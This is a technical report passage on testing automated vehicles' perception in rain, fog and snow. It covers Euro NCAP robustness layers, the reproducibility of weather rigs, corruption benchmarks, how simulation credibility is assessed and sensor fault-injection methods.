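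The incentive to handle bad weather is also small. Robustness layers account for about 10% of the score for frontal collisions. If ten layers apply to a scenario, each is worth about 1% of that score, so a manufacturer that ignores weather loses very little.

Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that Euro NCAP's programme is not fully independent where it relies on manufacturers' data. They describe this reliance as a transitional measure, adopted because some perception conditions cannot yet be tested reliably and at scale on a track. They expect robustness to count for more in later versions, and the next major update is due in 2029.

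Physical tests for lighting conditions are more developed than those for weather. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes a headlamp glare test in which a pedestrian crosses at night in front of a stationary oncoming car with its low beams on. The front of that car is 1.5 to 2.5 m behind the pedestrian's path. If Euro NCAP doubts a manufacturer's claim, it can ask a laboratory to run this test. The document specifies the positions precisely but gives no value in lux for the glare, so the difficulty may depend on which car the laboratory uses.

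*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* studied how the layers affect a long-range radar and a camera, but only for layers that a proving ground can produce, such as night and roadside objects. Rain and fog are missing from Euro NCAP's tests partly because the research behind those tests did not cover them. An authority that wanted to add them could keep Euro NCAP's scenarios, dummies and random selection, and replace the video clips with runs in measured rain and fog.

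### Getting the same result at two sites

Certification requires two laboratories to reach roughly the same verdict on the same vehicle. Their results differ a little even in dry weather, and Euro NCAP allows a difference of 2 km/h between the measured impact speed and the manufacturer's prediction.

Fog would add much larger differences. For example, a vehicle drives at 60 km/h, needs half a second to react, brakes at 6 m/s² and has only one sensor, the lidar with a range of 150 m in clear air. Two laboratories test it in fog and both report a visibility of 50 m, but the actual visibility is 45 m in the first and 55 m in the second. In the first, the vehicle detects the target at 26 m and hits it at 29 km/h. In the second, it detects the target at 30 m and hits it at 17 km/h. To keep the difference in impact speed within 2 km/h, the laboratories would have to match their visibility to within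 about 2 m.

Two laboratories probably can't both produce fog with a visibility of exactly 50 m, so it would be better not to compare single runs at that nominal level. Each laboratory could instead run the test at several visibilities, record the actual value each time, and report the densest fog in which the vehicle still stops. The results would then be comparable even if neither laboratory produced exactly 50 m.

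Artificial rain can also differ from its settings. CARISSMA's outdoor field, as described earlier, produces less rain than its settings indicate. According to measurements cited by Xia and colleagues, the rain at Cerema was 12% too strong at a setting of 17 mm/h and about 20% too weak at 50, 101 and 175 mm/h. In another experiment at Cerema, a lidar received fewer points from a target as the rain increased, then more again at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed this recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. Someone who saw only the settings might have concluded that the lidar worked better in very heavy rain.

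*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* argues that reproducibility matters more than the difference between artificial and natural weather. This is right for comparing two sensors in the same hall, because both face the same artificial rain. Reproducibility is not enough for certification, which must establish whether a vehicle can drive in natural rain up to its declared limit, because a rig can consistently produce rain that differs from natural rain.

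The test rig itself can also affect the result. Palao and colleagues found that traffic cones or a parked car beside the road could greatly reduce the performance of some vehicles. Euro NCAP requires 5 m of free space on each side and does not allow overhead gantries. A lane under a row of nozzles, or a chamber 5.5 m wide, cannot meet these conditions. A vehicle might therefore brake late because of the pipes and walls rather than the water. Testers can separate these effects by repeating every test in the same place with the water off and attributing only the difference to the weather.

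ISO is developing methods for testing perception sensors in adverse weather, based on its draft lidar standard, ISO/DIS 13228. A useful addition would be a reference kit that travels between laboratories, with a lidar, a camera and a few targets of known brightness. If the kit's lidar detects the black target at 40 m in one laboratory's rain and at 60 m in another's, the two rain conditions are not equivalent, even if the rain gauges give the same reading. The laboratories could then adjust their rigs before testing vehicles.

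## Simulating adverse conditions and proving the simulation can be trusted

Simulation can run all 1,024 combinations in the earlier motorway example, which a test site cannot realistically do. It can also place a simulated child in front of the car, where using a real one would be unacceptable, and produce snow at any time of year. But the results are useful to an authority only if the simulated condition affects the vehicle much as the real one would. The term "simulation" covers three quite different techniques: altering recorded data, modelling the physics of a sensor, and running the driving software in a virtual world.

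### Altering recorded data

The cheapest technique starts with a drive recorded in clear weather. To add fog to a camera image, software blends each pixel with the colour of the fog:

new pixel = old pixel × exp(−3d/V) + fog colour × (1 − exp(−3d/V))

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows and V is the visibility. At a visibility of 100 m, a pixel on a car 50 m away becomes 22% car and 78% fog. For lidar, the software weakens each echo, deletes points that would be too faint to detect and adds false points near the sensor.

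The streets and pedestrians are real, and the human-drawn labels still apply because nothing has moved. But the road is still dry, headlamps are off and other drivers keep their usual speed, as on a clear day. The simulation software also needs a distance for every pixel and has to estimate the ones lidar doesn't supply.

A recording also cannot respond to the vehicle. If the system under test would have started braking at 6 m/s² two seconds ago, the vehicle should now be 12 m farther back than the recording shows. Testing on recordings, which engineers call open-loop testing, can therefore measure detection but not whether the vehicle stops.

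Some developers now add weather to sensor data with generative AI instead of a formula. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 studies and found 41 that use generative AI more broadly, to create or modify sensor data or scenes. The resulting images can look much more natural, but the visibility in generated fog is unknown unless someone measures it. The generator may also blur out a distant cyclist but leave the cyclist's label in place.

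### Modelling the physics of a sensor

A physics-based model calculates what a sensor would measure in a virtual scene. For each lidar pulse, it finds the surface the pulse hits and calculates how much light returns, given its distance, angle and reflectivity. It then subtracts the light lost in fog or rain, adds the light that droplets scatter back, adds noise and determines whether the sensor would report a point.

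The tester can set the conditions in such a model as metres of visibility, or as rainfall in mm/h with a drop-size distribution, which is a major advantage for certification. However, every step needs a measured value, such as the reflectivity of wet black paint at the laser's wavelength. The last step also depends on how the sensor filters weak echoes, which manufacturers often keep secret.

Of the 28 sensor-modelling studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 14 cover only lidar, six only cameras and five only radar. An authority will therefore probably find weaker published support for a manufacturer's radar model than for its lidar model.

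### Running the real software in a virtual world

In a full driving simulation, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors measure next. If it brakes, the obstacle approaches more slowly. This closed loop makes it possible to test whether the vehicle stops as well as whether it detects the obstacle. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles distinguishes several arrangements by how much of the real vehicle takes part:

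- Software in the loop: the driving software, or code very close to the final version, runs on an ordinary computer.
- Hardware in the loop: the final software runs on the vehicle's own control unit, which receives simulated signals.
- Vehicle in the loop: a real car drives on a track or test bed while a computer supplies virtual surroundings.

Adding real hardware to a fog test doesn't necessarily make it better. If a real car on a track receives virtual camera images, its brakes are real but the fog is as artificial as in any other simulation. Some simulations skip perception and give the planner a perfect list of objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP's virtual-testing protocol permits idealised perception. This is acceptable for checking a braking decision, but it provides no evidence of how fog affects perception.

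### How a corruption benchmark is built and scored

Corruption benchmarks apply the first technique to a public dataset. The developers choose a set of corruptions, write a program for each and run it at several strengths, so the number of recordings grows quickly. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a lidar benchmark with 7,481 scenes, 25 corruptions and six severity levels, which makes 7,481 × 25 × 6 = 1,122,150 examples.

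The most widely used pair of benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, dates from 2023. *RoboFusion* (2024) reports that they include 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, applied only to the validation data so that detectors would train on clean recordings. Four of the corruptions simulate weather and light (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), ten affect the sensors, three involve motion, eight distort individual objects and two disturb the alignment between sensors. Each has five severity levels.

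Other benchmarks concentrate on particular sensors. *Robo3D* (2023) corrupts lidar data from four datasets. RoboBEV applies eight corruptions to camera images, including excess brightness and darkness. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that corrupts nuScenes camera and lidar data together to test detectors that fuse them. *Robo3D* also calls two of its datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, but their corruptions differ from those in the other datasets with the same names, so a manufacturer that quotes a score "on nuScenes-C" needs to state which dataset it used.

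There are three common ways to express the result. If A is the score on clean data and A_c the average score under corruption c, then

drop = A − A_c

retained performance = A_c / A

relative corruption error = (A − A_c) / A

Some benchmarks instead compare a detector's errors with those of a reference detector. With B_c as the reference detector's score,

corruption error = (1 − A_c) / (1 − B_c)

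A value below 1 means the detector makes fewer errors than the reference. *On the Robustness of 3D Object Detectors* (Albreiki, 2022) adapted this measure from image classification to detection by using mean average precision (mAP).

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the fog of nuScenes-C, the camera-based detector BEVFormer falls from 41.65% to 32.76% mAP and the lidar-based CenterPoint from 59.28% to 43.78%, so BEVFormer retains 79% of its score and CenterPoint 74%. But CenterPoint still scores much higher in fog, and its corruption error with BEVFormer as the reference is (1 − 0.4378) / (1 − 0.3276) = 0.84. An authority should therefore look at the corrupted score, since a detector that performs poorly in clean conditions can retain all of its score and still perform poorly.

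### Where the leading detectors stand

In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare their detector RoboDistill with its predecessor, RoboFusion, and with BEVFormer and CenterPoint on nuScenes-C. The figures are mAP in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
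|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| RoboFusion | Cameras and lidar | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| RoboDistill | Cameras and lidar | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

By this measure, RoboDistill nearly solves the weather problem, retaining at least 96% of its clean score in all four conditions. It loses far more when the lidar's field of view shrinks. Even a camera-only version scores 51.0% in snow, compared with 53.3% on clean data, while BEVFormer detects almost nothing in snow.

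Some of this progress may come from training on the same types of corruption used in the test. The benchmark was meant to test detectors on corruptions absent from their training. However, before training the detector, Song and colleagues trained its image model to restore clean driving images from corrupted copies, using every corruption type the benchmark defines. On KITTI-C, replacing the general image model with this one raised average precision for cars in rain from 56.8% to 86.8%. On nuScenes-C, it added only 2.6 points in rain but 10.7 in sunlight. The training also adapted the model to driving scenes, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

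In certification, a company could tune its system to a benchmark's synthetic weather, as it could to a published list of track tests. The problem is worse with synthetic weather because the company can run the benchmark's program on as many images as it likes. Learning to remove one program's snow may help little with real snow. An authority that uses synthetic weather should at least generate some of it with a program the manufacturer has not had access to.

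The scores also don't measure processing time. The largest version of RoboDistill processes three frames per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, so a car at 90 km/h travels 8.3 m between frames. The smallest version scores only slightly lower in fog, at 67.6%, but its 5.8 frames per second would still be slow for a motorway.

Competitions reduce the tuning problem by keeping the final test data hidden. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest with 143 teams from 16 countries. In one of its five tracks, models that process both images and language answered questions about driving scenes under visual corruption. The winning team scored 61.0% overall, against 43.5% for the organisers' baseline. In the final phase, it answered every question about the corruption itself correctly but averaged only 60.4% over all the questions, which suggests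 that recognising that an image is degraded is much easier than understanding the scene in it.

Another track tested lidar detectors with sensors mounted in unfamiliar places. The best entry reached 78.4% mAP, compared with 60.5% for the baseline. Kong and colleagues ranked entries by mAP, so this entry won even though its speed estimates were off by 2.57 m/s on average, compared with 0.58 m/s for the runner-up.

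### The CARLA study of perception sensitivity

Corruption benchmarks rarely connect detection scores to a vehicle's stopping distance, but a February 2026 study by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, does. They used CARLA, a driving simulator that also appears in 45 of the 235 studies in the reality-gap survey. A virtual car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h while five image-recognition models (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) were run to detect the sign.

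The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to a heavily obscured one. This made 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather, graffiti and altered signs.

The researchers averaged the five models' confidence that a stop sign was present. To pass, this average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the car's calculated stopping distance. It then had to stay at or above that level, because a vehicle that stops detecting a sign may release its brakes. In one rainy night scenario, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m from the sign and then fell to 0.55 three metres later.

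Many scenarios passed. These are some of the cases that the study describes in detail:

| Weather and light | Sign | Confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Partly hidden by an ambulance | About 0 |
| Day, 67% rain | Partly hidden by an ambulance | 0.05 |
| 100% cloud and rain, 57% fog, sun at 10° | Partly hidden by a tree | 0.70 |
| Clear day | Altered colour and texture | 0.40 |
| Clear, sun at −10° | Altered colour and texture | 0.40 |
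| 71% fog, sun at 10° | Altered colour and texture | 0.02 |

With the altered sign, fog and a lower sun reduced confidence from 0.40 to almost zero. In the wider results, more fog also consistently reduced performance at all four degrees of obstruction. But an ambulance blocking the sign on a clear day reduced performance more than a tree blocking it in a storm. How much of the sign is visible can evidently matter more than the weather, and a weather test with an unobstructed target would not show this.

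The results support testing in darkness more strongly than testing with low sun in the camera. The lowest sun setting in the first set was 10° below the horizon, which is night or dusk rather than glare. The study describes one case at that angle as severe glare, but confidence at the stopping distance was no lower in that case than on a clear day.

The pass criterion was also too lenient in rain, because it used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. On a wet road, the car would need about 32 m to stop, as calculated earlier. Although CARLA can run closed-loop tests, this was an open-loop test of perception, because the car kept a constant speed whatever the models detected.

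The researchers checked their findings with two real drives past a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 16 km/h, the models found the sign from about 28 m away, but their average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m before recovering. At 40 km/h, confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 m, with all five models wrongly agreeing that there was no sign. The drives confirm that confidence can drop sharply or rise too late outside the simulator. However, the sign was hard to detect because a person was in front of it, so the drives do little to validate the simulated fog and rain. The researchers acknowledge that CARLA's weather effects are simplified and that its images lack motion blur at speed.

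### Why severity level 3 has no physical unit

Neither fog at "67%" in CARLA nor fog at "level 3" on nuScenes-C corresponds to a visibility in metres. Song and colleagues state that the nuScenes-C levels are not calibrated in units such as snowfall or visibility. The benchmark's designers defined them by a program's settings, such as the number and size of the white flakes it draws. Level 3 snow is worse than level 2 snow, but the difference in millimetres per hour is unknown, as is whether level 3 snow is as rare as level 3 fog.

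Some corruptions are easier to interpret because their levels have an obvious meaning for a vehicle's designer. *Robo3D*, for example, imitates cheaper lidars by removing laser beams. For nuScenes, which was recorded with a 32-beam lidar, the settings are 24, 16 and 12 beams.

Averaging over levels makes the problem worse. Suppose one detector scores 60% at all five levels and another scores 75, 72, 68, 55 and 30%, so both average 60%. If the declared operational design domain (ODD) ends at the equivalent of level 3, the second detector is better inside it but worse outside it, by 30 percentage points at level 5. An authority would need to know which level corresponds to the ODD limit, and the benchmark gives no way to determine this.

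Testers can measure visibility in simulated fog the same way they measure it in real fog. They place a black target at several distances in the virtual scene, record its contrast and calculate visibility with the formula used in fog chambers. This takes little work and would make simulated and physical fog tests comparable, at least for a camera. Rain and snow need more than a contrast measurement, because many small drops and a few large flakes can cause the same loss of contrast.

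### Comparing synthetic weather with the real thing

Measurement can confirm that simulated fog has the intended density, but not that a detector responds to it as it would to real fog. The difference between simulated and real results is called the reality gap. Few published studies test this gap for weather. Out of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues list only three that used a chamber to produce artificial rain, fog or spray.

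Results from different experiments suggest that the gap between simulated and real rain could be large. CenterPoint loses about 5% of its score in the synthetic rain of nuScenes-C. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, PointPillars, another lidar detector, lost 39% in real rain in Kirkland. The comparison is rough because the detectors and datasets differ, and because about a fifth of nuScenes frames already contain real rain, so CenterPoint was trained on some rain and PointPillars was not. Even so, a developer who relied on the synthetic figure could have badly underestimated the effect of real rain.

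Using a rain rig as the reference introduces a second gap, between the rig and natural rain. If the rig's drops are too small and slow, a simulation adjusted to match it would reproduce that error, and comparing the two would not reveal it. The final comparison should therefore include some natural weather, even if the tester cannot control it.

Of the 235 studies in the survey, 179 try to reduce the reality gap and 222 report some kind of evaluation. But only 61 use measures from at least two of four groups (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three use all four. An image can become more realistic without changing what the vehicle does, although better images are usually presented as progress. A small timing error can cause a collision where the vehicle would otherwise have stopped just in time.

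These are counts of publications, and the survey does not grade their quality. It covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so manufacturers may have better unpublished evidence. Much of the published evidence would also be hard for outsiders to check, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other materials.

A more useful comparison would run the same software through matched simulated and physical tests and count the verdicts. Suppose that 100 matched fog tests give these results:

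| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 10 |

The simulation matches the track result in 90% of tests, but it misses four of the vehicle's 14 failures on the track, or 29%. These misses create false confidence, which is more dangerous than the six false alarms, where the vehicle fails only in simulation. False alarms mostly waste engineers' time. A single agreement figure doesn't distinguish between the two errors, so a manufacturer should report how many tests passed in both settings, failed in both, failed only on the track and failed only in simulation, separately for each kind of weather.

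### Assessing credibility step by step

An authority needs some way to decide whether a particular simulation is good enough for a particular claim. The European Commission's regulation sets out a procedure in Part 4 of Annex III. It covers the simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. For a manufacturer that wants to use simulated fog, the work could proceed as follows:

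1. **Define the use.** The manufacturer states what it will test, such as stopping for a pedestrian at visibilities of 50 to 200 m. It lists the model's assumptions and justifies how much difference from reality it can accept.
2. **Decide how much checking is needed.** This depends on how seriously a wrong result could hurt someone and how much the simulation influences the system. Fog evidence for an approval would warrant a full assessment.
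3. **Control versions and people.** The manufacturer keeps every version that produced certification data, links each result to its version and documents the training of the staff involved.
4. **Document the data.** It records which measurements it used to adjust and validate the model, including their quality. Fog data from a single chamber would be a limitation to disclose here.
5. **Check the program.** Engineers look for coding and numerical errors, then vary the inputs to find the ones that matter most. For rain, drop size should come out near the top, given its large effect on lidar.
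6. **Compare with reality.** They compare measures such as detection rate, time to collision and the moment of braking with physical results. They can validate the sensor model separately, then the whole chain.
7. **Estimate the uncertainty.** They estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model, carry it through to the result and add a safety margin.
8. **Hand over the evidence.** The manufacturer puts everything in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews it and may run physical tests.

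The seventh step can change whether a simulated run counts as a pass. Suppose that in matched fog runs the real vehicle detects a pedestrian 2 m later than the simulated vehicle on average, with a standard deviation of 3 m. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a margin of 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 m covers about 98% of runs. A simulated stop 6 m short of the pedestrian would then not count as a pass, even though the simulation shows no collision. The regulation also requires that manufacturers can exactly repeat runs of models that use randomness, so that an authority can examine a surprising result, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian behind simulated snowflakes.

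The procedure covers documentation thoroughly but leaves the manufacturer to propose the required accuracy thresholds, so one company might accept a 2 m error in detection distance and another 10 m. Physical tests by the authority are optional. The regulation also calls for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation will perform the same way outside them, which no finite set of tests can establish. For example, if a fog model agrees with physical tests at visibilities of 200 m and 100 m, there is some reason to trust it at 150 m but much less at 50 m, where light that the fog scatters back into the sensor may dominate.

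### The new ISO specification

Until recently, there was no international method for this kind of assessment. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 that ISO had issued one, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on the qualification of virtual test environments. The University of Warwick's WMG and Transport Canada, Canada's transport ministry, led the work. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less consensus behind it.

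The specification qualifies a simulation at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The third is easy to neglect, but a fog model that is accurate for a 905 nm lidar can give misleading results if another team uses it for a 1550 nm sensor.

According to Highways News, manufacturers can use the specification to support the evidence they submit under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. This seems right, because a qualified simulation gives more reliable results, but an authority still has to judge whether the manufacturer tested the right things. Wayve, a developer of automated driving software that contributed to the specification, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. These probably include simulators that learn to generate sensor data from recorded drives. Such a simulator may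 reproduce a recorded road almost perfectly but still be wrong once the vehicle departs from the recording by braking or swerving.

### What simulation can establish alone

Simulation is strongest where the simulated input is identical to the real one. A camera that sends no images produces the same absence of data on a test bench as on the road, whereas simulated fog is always an approximation. The need for physical confirmation therefore depends on the claim:

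| Claim | Can simulation carry it alone? | Physical evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software responds correctly when camera data stop | Largely, if it runs on the vehicle's own computer | A few runs to confirm the timing |
| A small software update has not made known scenarios worse | Usually, if perception is unchanged | New sensor tests if perception has changed |
| The vehicle can stop once it has detected an obstacle | Yes, within the range of a validated braking model | Braking measurements on dry and wet roads |
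| Perception detects a pedestrian at 40 m in fog with 100 m visibility | No | Runs in measured fog |
| The vehicle stops safely throughout its declared range of fog | No, but it can fill the gaps between physical tests | Runs at the limit and at several points inside it |
| The vehicle copes with snow or spray | No | Natural snow, and spray from a real lorry |
| The system causes fewer than a stated number of deaths per hour | No | Data on exposure, and monitoring after sale |

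When the purpose is to find weaknesses, a failure in simulation needs less evidence that the simulation is accurate than a pass does, because engineers can investigate the failure at once and discard it if it is a false alarm. An authority that wants to refuse approval because of the failure should normally reproduce it on the track first, unless the manufacturer accepts the result.

For the motorway system, the manufacturer could simulate all 1,024 combinations, and the results could then guide which cases are tested physically. The authority would test some cases that the simulated vehicle only just passed, since a small error in the simulation could have turned a failure into a pass. It should also test a random selection of the cases the vehicle passed comfortably. If the simulation omits something important, such as water on the radar's cover, the real vehicle may fail in cases that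 looked easy, and testing only the narrow passes could miss those failures. A track failure in one of the randomly selected cases would cast doubt on every simulated pass that relied on the same model.

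## Testing responses to sensor failure

Testers can reproduce a complete camera failure more easily than fog, but sensors can also fail in many other ways. A complete loss of data may be one of the less dangerous failures because it is easy to notice.

### Types of sensor failure

| Failure | What the software receives | Simplest way to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Nothing, or an empty scan | Missing data |
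| Partial blockage | A view that is partly dark, blurred or empty | A patch that stays in place while the scenery moves |
| Frozen frames | The same image or scan again and again | Old timestamps or identical frames |
| Dropped or delayed data | Gaps, or a correct view of an earlier moment | Frame numbers and timestamps |
| Noise | Real data plus random points or pixels | Comparison with a healthy sensor's usual noise |
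| Plausible but wrong data | A realistic scene with a false or missing object | Disagreement with another sensor |

In the fault-injection toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released in November 2026, a camera whose driver software crashes keeps delivering its last good image, while a crashed lidar or radar delivers an empty scan. A car at 90 km/h covers 50 m during a two-second freeze, and a pedestrian who steps out in that time never appears in the image. A freeze is hardest to notice when the car is waiting at a red light, because successive images then look almost the same even when the camera is working. But the noise in each new image is always slightly different, so two identical images are a warning sign.

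The toolkit also simulates late data, delaying them by 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames depending on the severity level. For its camera and lidar, which record ten frames per second, the longest delay is 0.8 seconds. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 90 km/h moves 20 m in that time, so the software places the lorry 20 m too far away unless it corrects for the data's true age. The radar records only four frames per second, so the same severity level means a delay of two seconds and an error of 50 m. A tester who wants to compare sensors should set delays in seconds.

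The effect of mud, ice or a crack depends on its position as well as its size. A patch of mud that blocks 2° of a camera's view covers little of the image, but it hides a strip 35 cm wide at 10 m and 3.5 m wide at 100 m, which is enough to hide a whole car. The percentage of the lens covered is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the tester also reports where the patch is. Ice and cracks can be worse than an opaque patch of the same size because they scatter light into the rest of the image.

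Plausible but wrong data are the hardest to detect. A radar signal that bounces off a tunnel wall can produce a ghost car with a realistic position and speed. The data arrive on time and in the right format, so checks for missing, old or noisy data find nothing. A comparison with another sensor may expose the error, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. If only the radar reports a car at night, braking could cause a rear-end collision if the car is a ghost, and failing to brake could be fatal if it is a real car with its lights off. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 paper, proposes a framework for injecting such false perceptions without tying them to one component.

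### The Milan toolkit

Possenti and colleagues sort faults into five classes by root cause. Their toolkit has 94 routines that imitate the faults' symptoms.

| Class | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser shortens the lidar's range | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Mud covers part of the sensor's window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | A radar points slightly to one side | 4 | 2 | 3 |
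| Software | The lower half of an image is missing | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | A cracked lens lets in moisture | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The small number of radar hardware routines probably reflects a lack of research more than the reliability of radars, since the researchers found fewer studies of radar faults than of camera or lidar faults.

The toolkit alters recorded data from Boreas, a driving dataset that covers several seasons. The tester specifies which faults affect which frames or has the program generate a random plan. Each fault lasts for a series of consecutive frames, called a burst. A crack keeps the same shape throughout its burst, while electronic noise changes from frame to frame. Slow faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen through the four severity levels, from mild to extreme. For every altered frame, the toolkit records the fault, its severity and the random seed, so another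 laboratory can reproduce the run exactly.

Some of the levels have a physical basis. If a share f of a radar antenna's elements fails, the toolkit reduces the signal by

loss = −20 × log₁₀(1 − f) decibels

With half the elements dead, the loss is 6 decibels, which leaves a quarter of the echo's power. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of that power, so a range of 200 m would fall to about 141 m. The researchers estimated most of the other levels themselves and have not calibrated any of them against real damaged sensors.

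The researchers also did not measure the effect on detection. They applied the faults to one frame from each sensor but did not run a detector on the results. For several of the lidar and radar pictures, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the largest effect, so these pictures show unusually bad cases. They recommend using the toolkit's results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. An authority could therefore use the toolkit to find weaknesses, such as a detector that already fails at the mild level, but a pass at the extreme level would prove little.

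### What ISO 26262 requires, and where it stops

ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A loose connector is a fault, the corrupted image it causes is an error, and the vehicle's resulting inability to detect the car ahead is a failure. The standard also separates random hardware failures, such as a weakening laser, from systematic ones, such as a firmware bug in every car of the same model.

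Developers have to identify the hazards, add safety mechanisms such as a check for frozen images, and show that they work. As Possenti and colleagues note, fault injection is a common way to demonstrate diagnostic coverage, which is the share of the hardware's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect. If a camera fails 1,000 times per billion hours and its checks detect 950 of those failures, the coverage is 95%. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each with one such camera and driven 400 hours a year, would still have two undetected failures a year.

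The coverage calculation has to weight each type of fault by how often it occurs. If a tester injects 20 types of fault and the checks catch 19, coverage is 95% when all the types are equally common. If the missed type is a loose connector that causes a third of all failures, coverage is 67%.

The mechanism also has to respond in time. The standard's fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Suppose a car keeps its lane using a single camera, whose image freezes just before a bend with a radius of 500 m. If the car continues straight at 90 km/h, it will be 1 m out of position after 1.3 seconds. On a straight road, the same fault might be harmless for much longer, so a response time measured there would not show that the mechanism is fast enough.

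Fault injection does not cover a camera that detects too little in fog, because its lens, chip and software all work as designed. That hazard belongs to ISO 21448. Mud on the lens is harder to assign to either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 because the camera's electronics still work. A manufacturer could demonstrate excellent diagnostic coverage of those electronics and still sell a car that keeps driving with a covered camera. The EU's fault test for driverless vehicles has a similar gap, since it simulates a unit that has failed internally. Authorities should require blockage tests regardless of which standard the manufacturer assigns them to.

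### Running a fault-injection test

The tester first chooses where to introduce the fault. Each place leaves some part of the system untested.

| Injection point | Example | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the lens | A panel covers the camera | Faults in the electronics |
| Sensor output | A device replaces the camera's images | The camera's own self-checks |
| Vehicle network | A device delays or drops messages | Faults inside the sensor |
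| Driving software | A program deletes a car from the object list | Nearly all of perception |

Testers who inject a fault at the sensor output need to account for the error code that a real camera with a dead chip may send along with a blank image. If they blank the image but leave the code at "healthy", the test may be harder than a real failure. If they send only the error code, the test is too easy, because the vehicle doesn't have to detect the failure from the images. Running both versions shows how much the vehicle depends on the camera's self-diagnosis.

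Testers must next choose how the failure develops over time. A sudden failure is the simplest to time. A gradual one tests whether the software comes to accept the sensor's decline, for example by treating each day's slightly shorter lidar range as normal. An intermittent fault can go undetected. Suppose a loose connector interrupts the camera for 0.3 seconds every five seconds, and the monitoring software raises an alarm only after a full second without images. The alarm never sounds, although a car at 90 km/h travels 7.5 m during each interruption.

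The fault should last long enough for the vehicle to complete its response. Some runs should also end the fault early to check that the vehicle does not resume normal driving after only one good frame.

The traffic situation determines what the vehicle has to do with its remaining sensors. A camera failure on an empty road tests little more than the warning light. A better test uses a stopped car ahead and varies the moment of failure. Suppose that the vehicle drives at 90 km/h, normally detects the stopped car at 100 m and needs 65 m to stop. The tester should trigger the failure in separate runs:

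- at 120 m, before the vehicle has detected the car
- at 80 m, after detection but before braking has to start
- at 40 m, during braking

The last run may look redundant, but software that loses the object from its list when the camera fails could release the brakes.

For every run, the tester records when the fault began, when the system detected it, which objects the system still reported and what the vehicle did. All the recordings need a common clock, because a timing error of 0.2 seconds corresponds to 5 m of travel at 25 m/s. The tester should also repeat the scenario without a fault, because a vehicle that brakes late with a failed radar may also brake late when the radar works.

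Possenti and colleagues list several tools for testing the vehicle's response in simulation, including CarFASE, which injects faults into CARLA. Another tool, DriveFI, searches for the faults that most affect safety, which could help a tester choose among thousands of possible runs.

### Covering the sensors of a real car

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), part of a consumer rating, gives the most detailed public procedure for blocking sensors. The laboratory covers each sensor in turn before the car starts, while it is moving with the assistance system off, and while it is moving with the system on. The main criterion is whether the system prevents activation or switches itself off. For cameras and lidars, the laboratory repeats the test with the left or right half of the view covered, chosen at random.

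Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025) specifies materials for covering sensors. The laboratory covers the forward radar with a piece of absorbing foam, 200 by 200 mm and 10 mm thick, from the skirts of the dummy car used in crash-avoidance tests. It covers a windscreen camera with a solid, dark, opaque piece. If the car is already moving, the cover must go from fully off to fully on within two seconds. The document specifies no material for lidar, so laboratories may use covers that differ in how much laser light they absorb or reflect.

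The foam weakens the radar's signal by about 50 decibels over the round trip. By the fourth-root rule, a range of 200 m would shrink to about 11 m. A "blocked" radar may therefore still detect a car directly in front of it, and the procedure allows a second layer of foam if that happens.

The procedure is cheap and repeatable, but a clean dark panel is easier to recognise than most real dirt. Mud dries unevenly, and a thin layer of salt makes the whole image hazy without fully hiding any part of it. An authority could add translucent covers that remove, for example, 25%, 50% and 75% of the contrast to find the point at which the system reacts.

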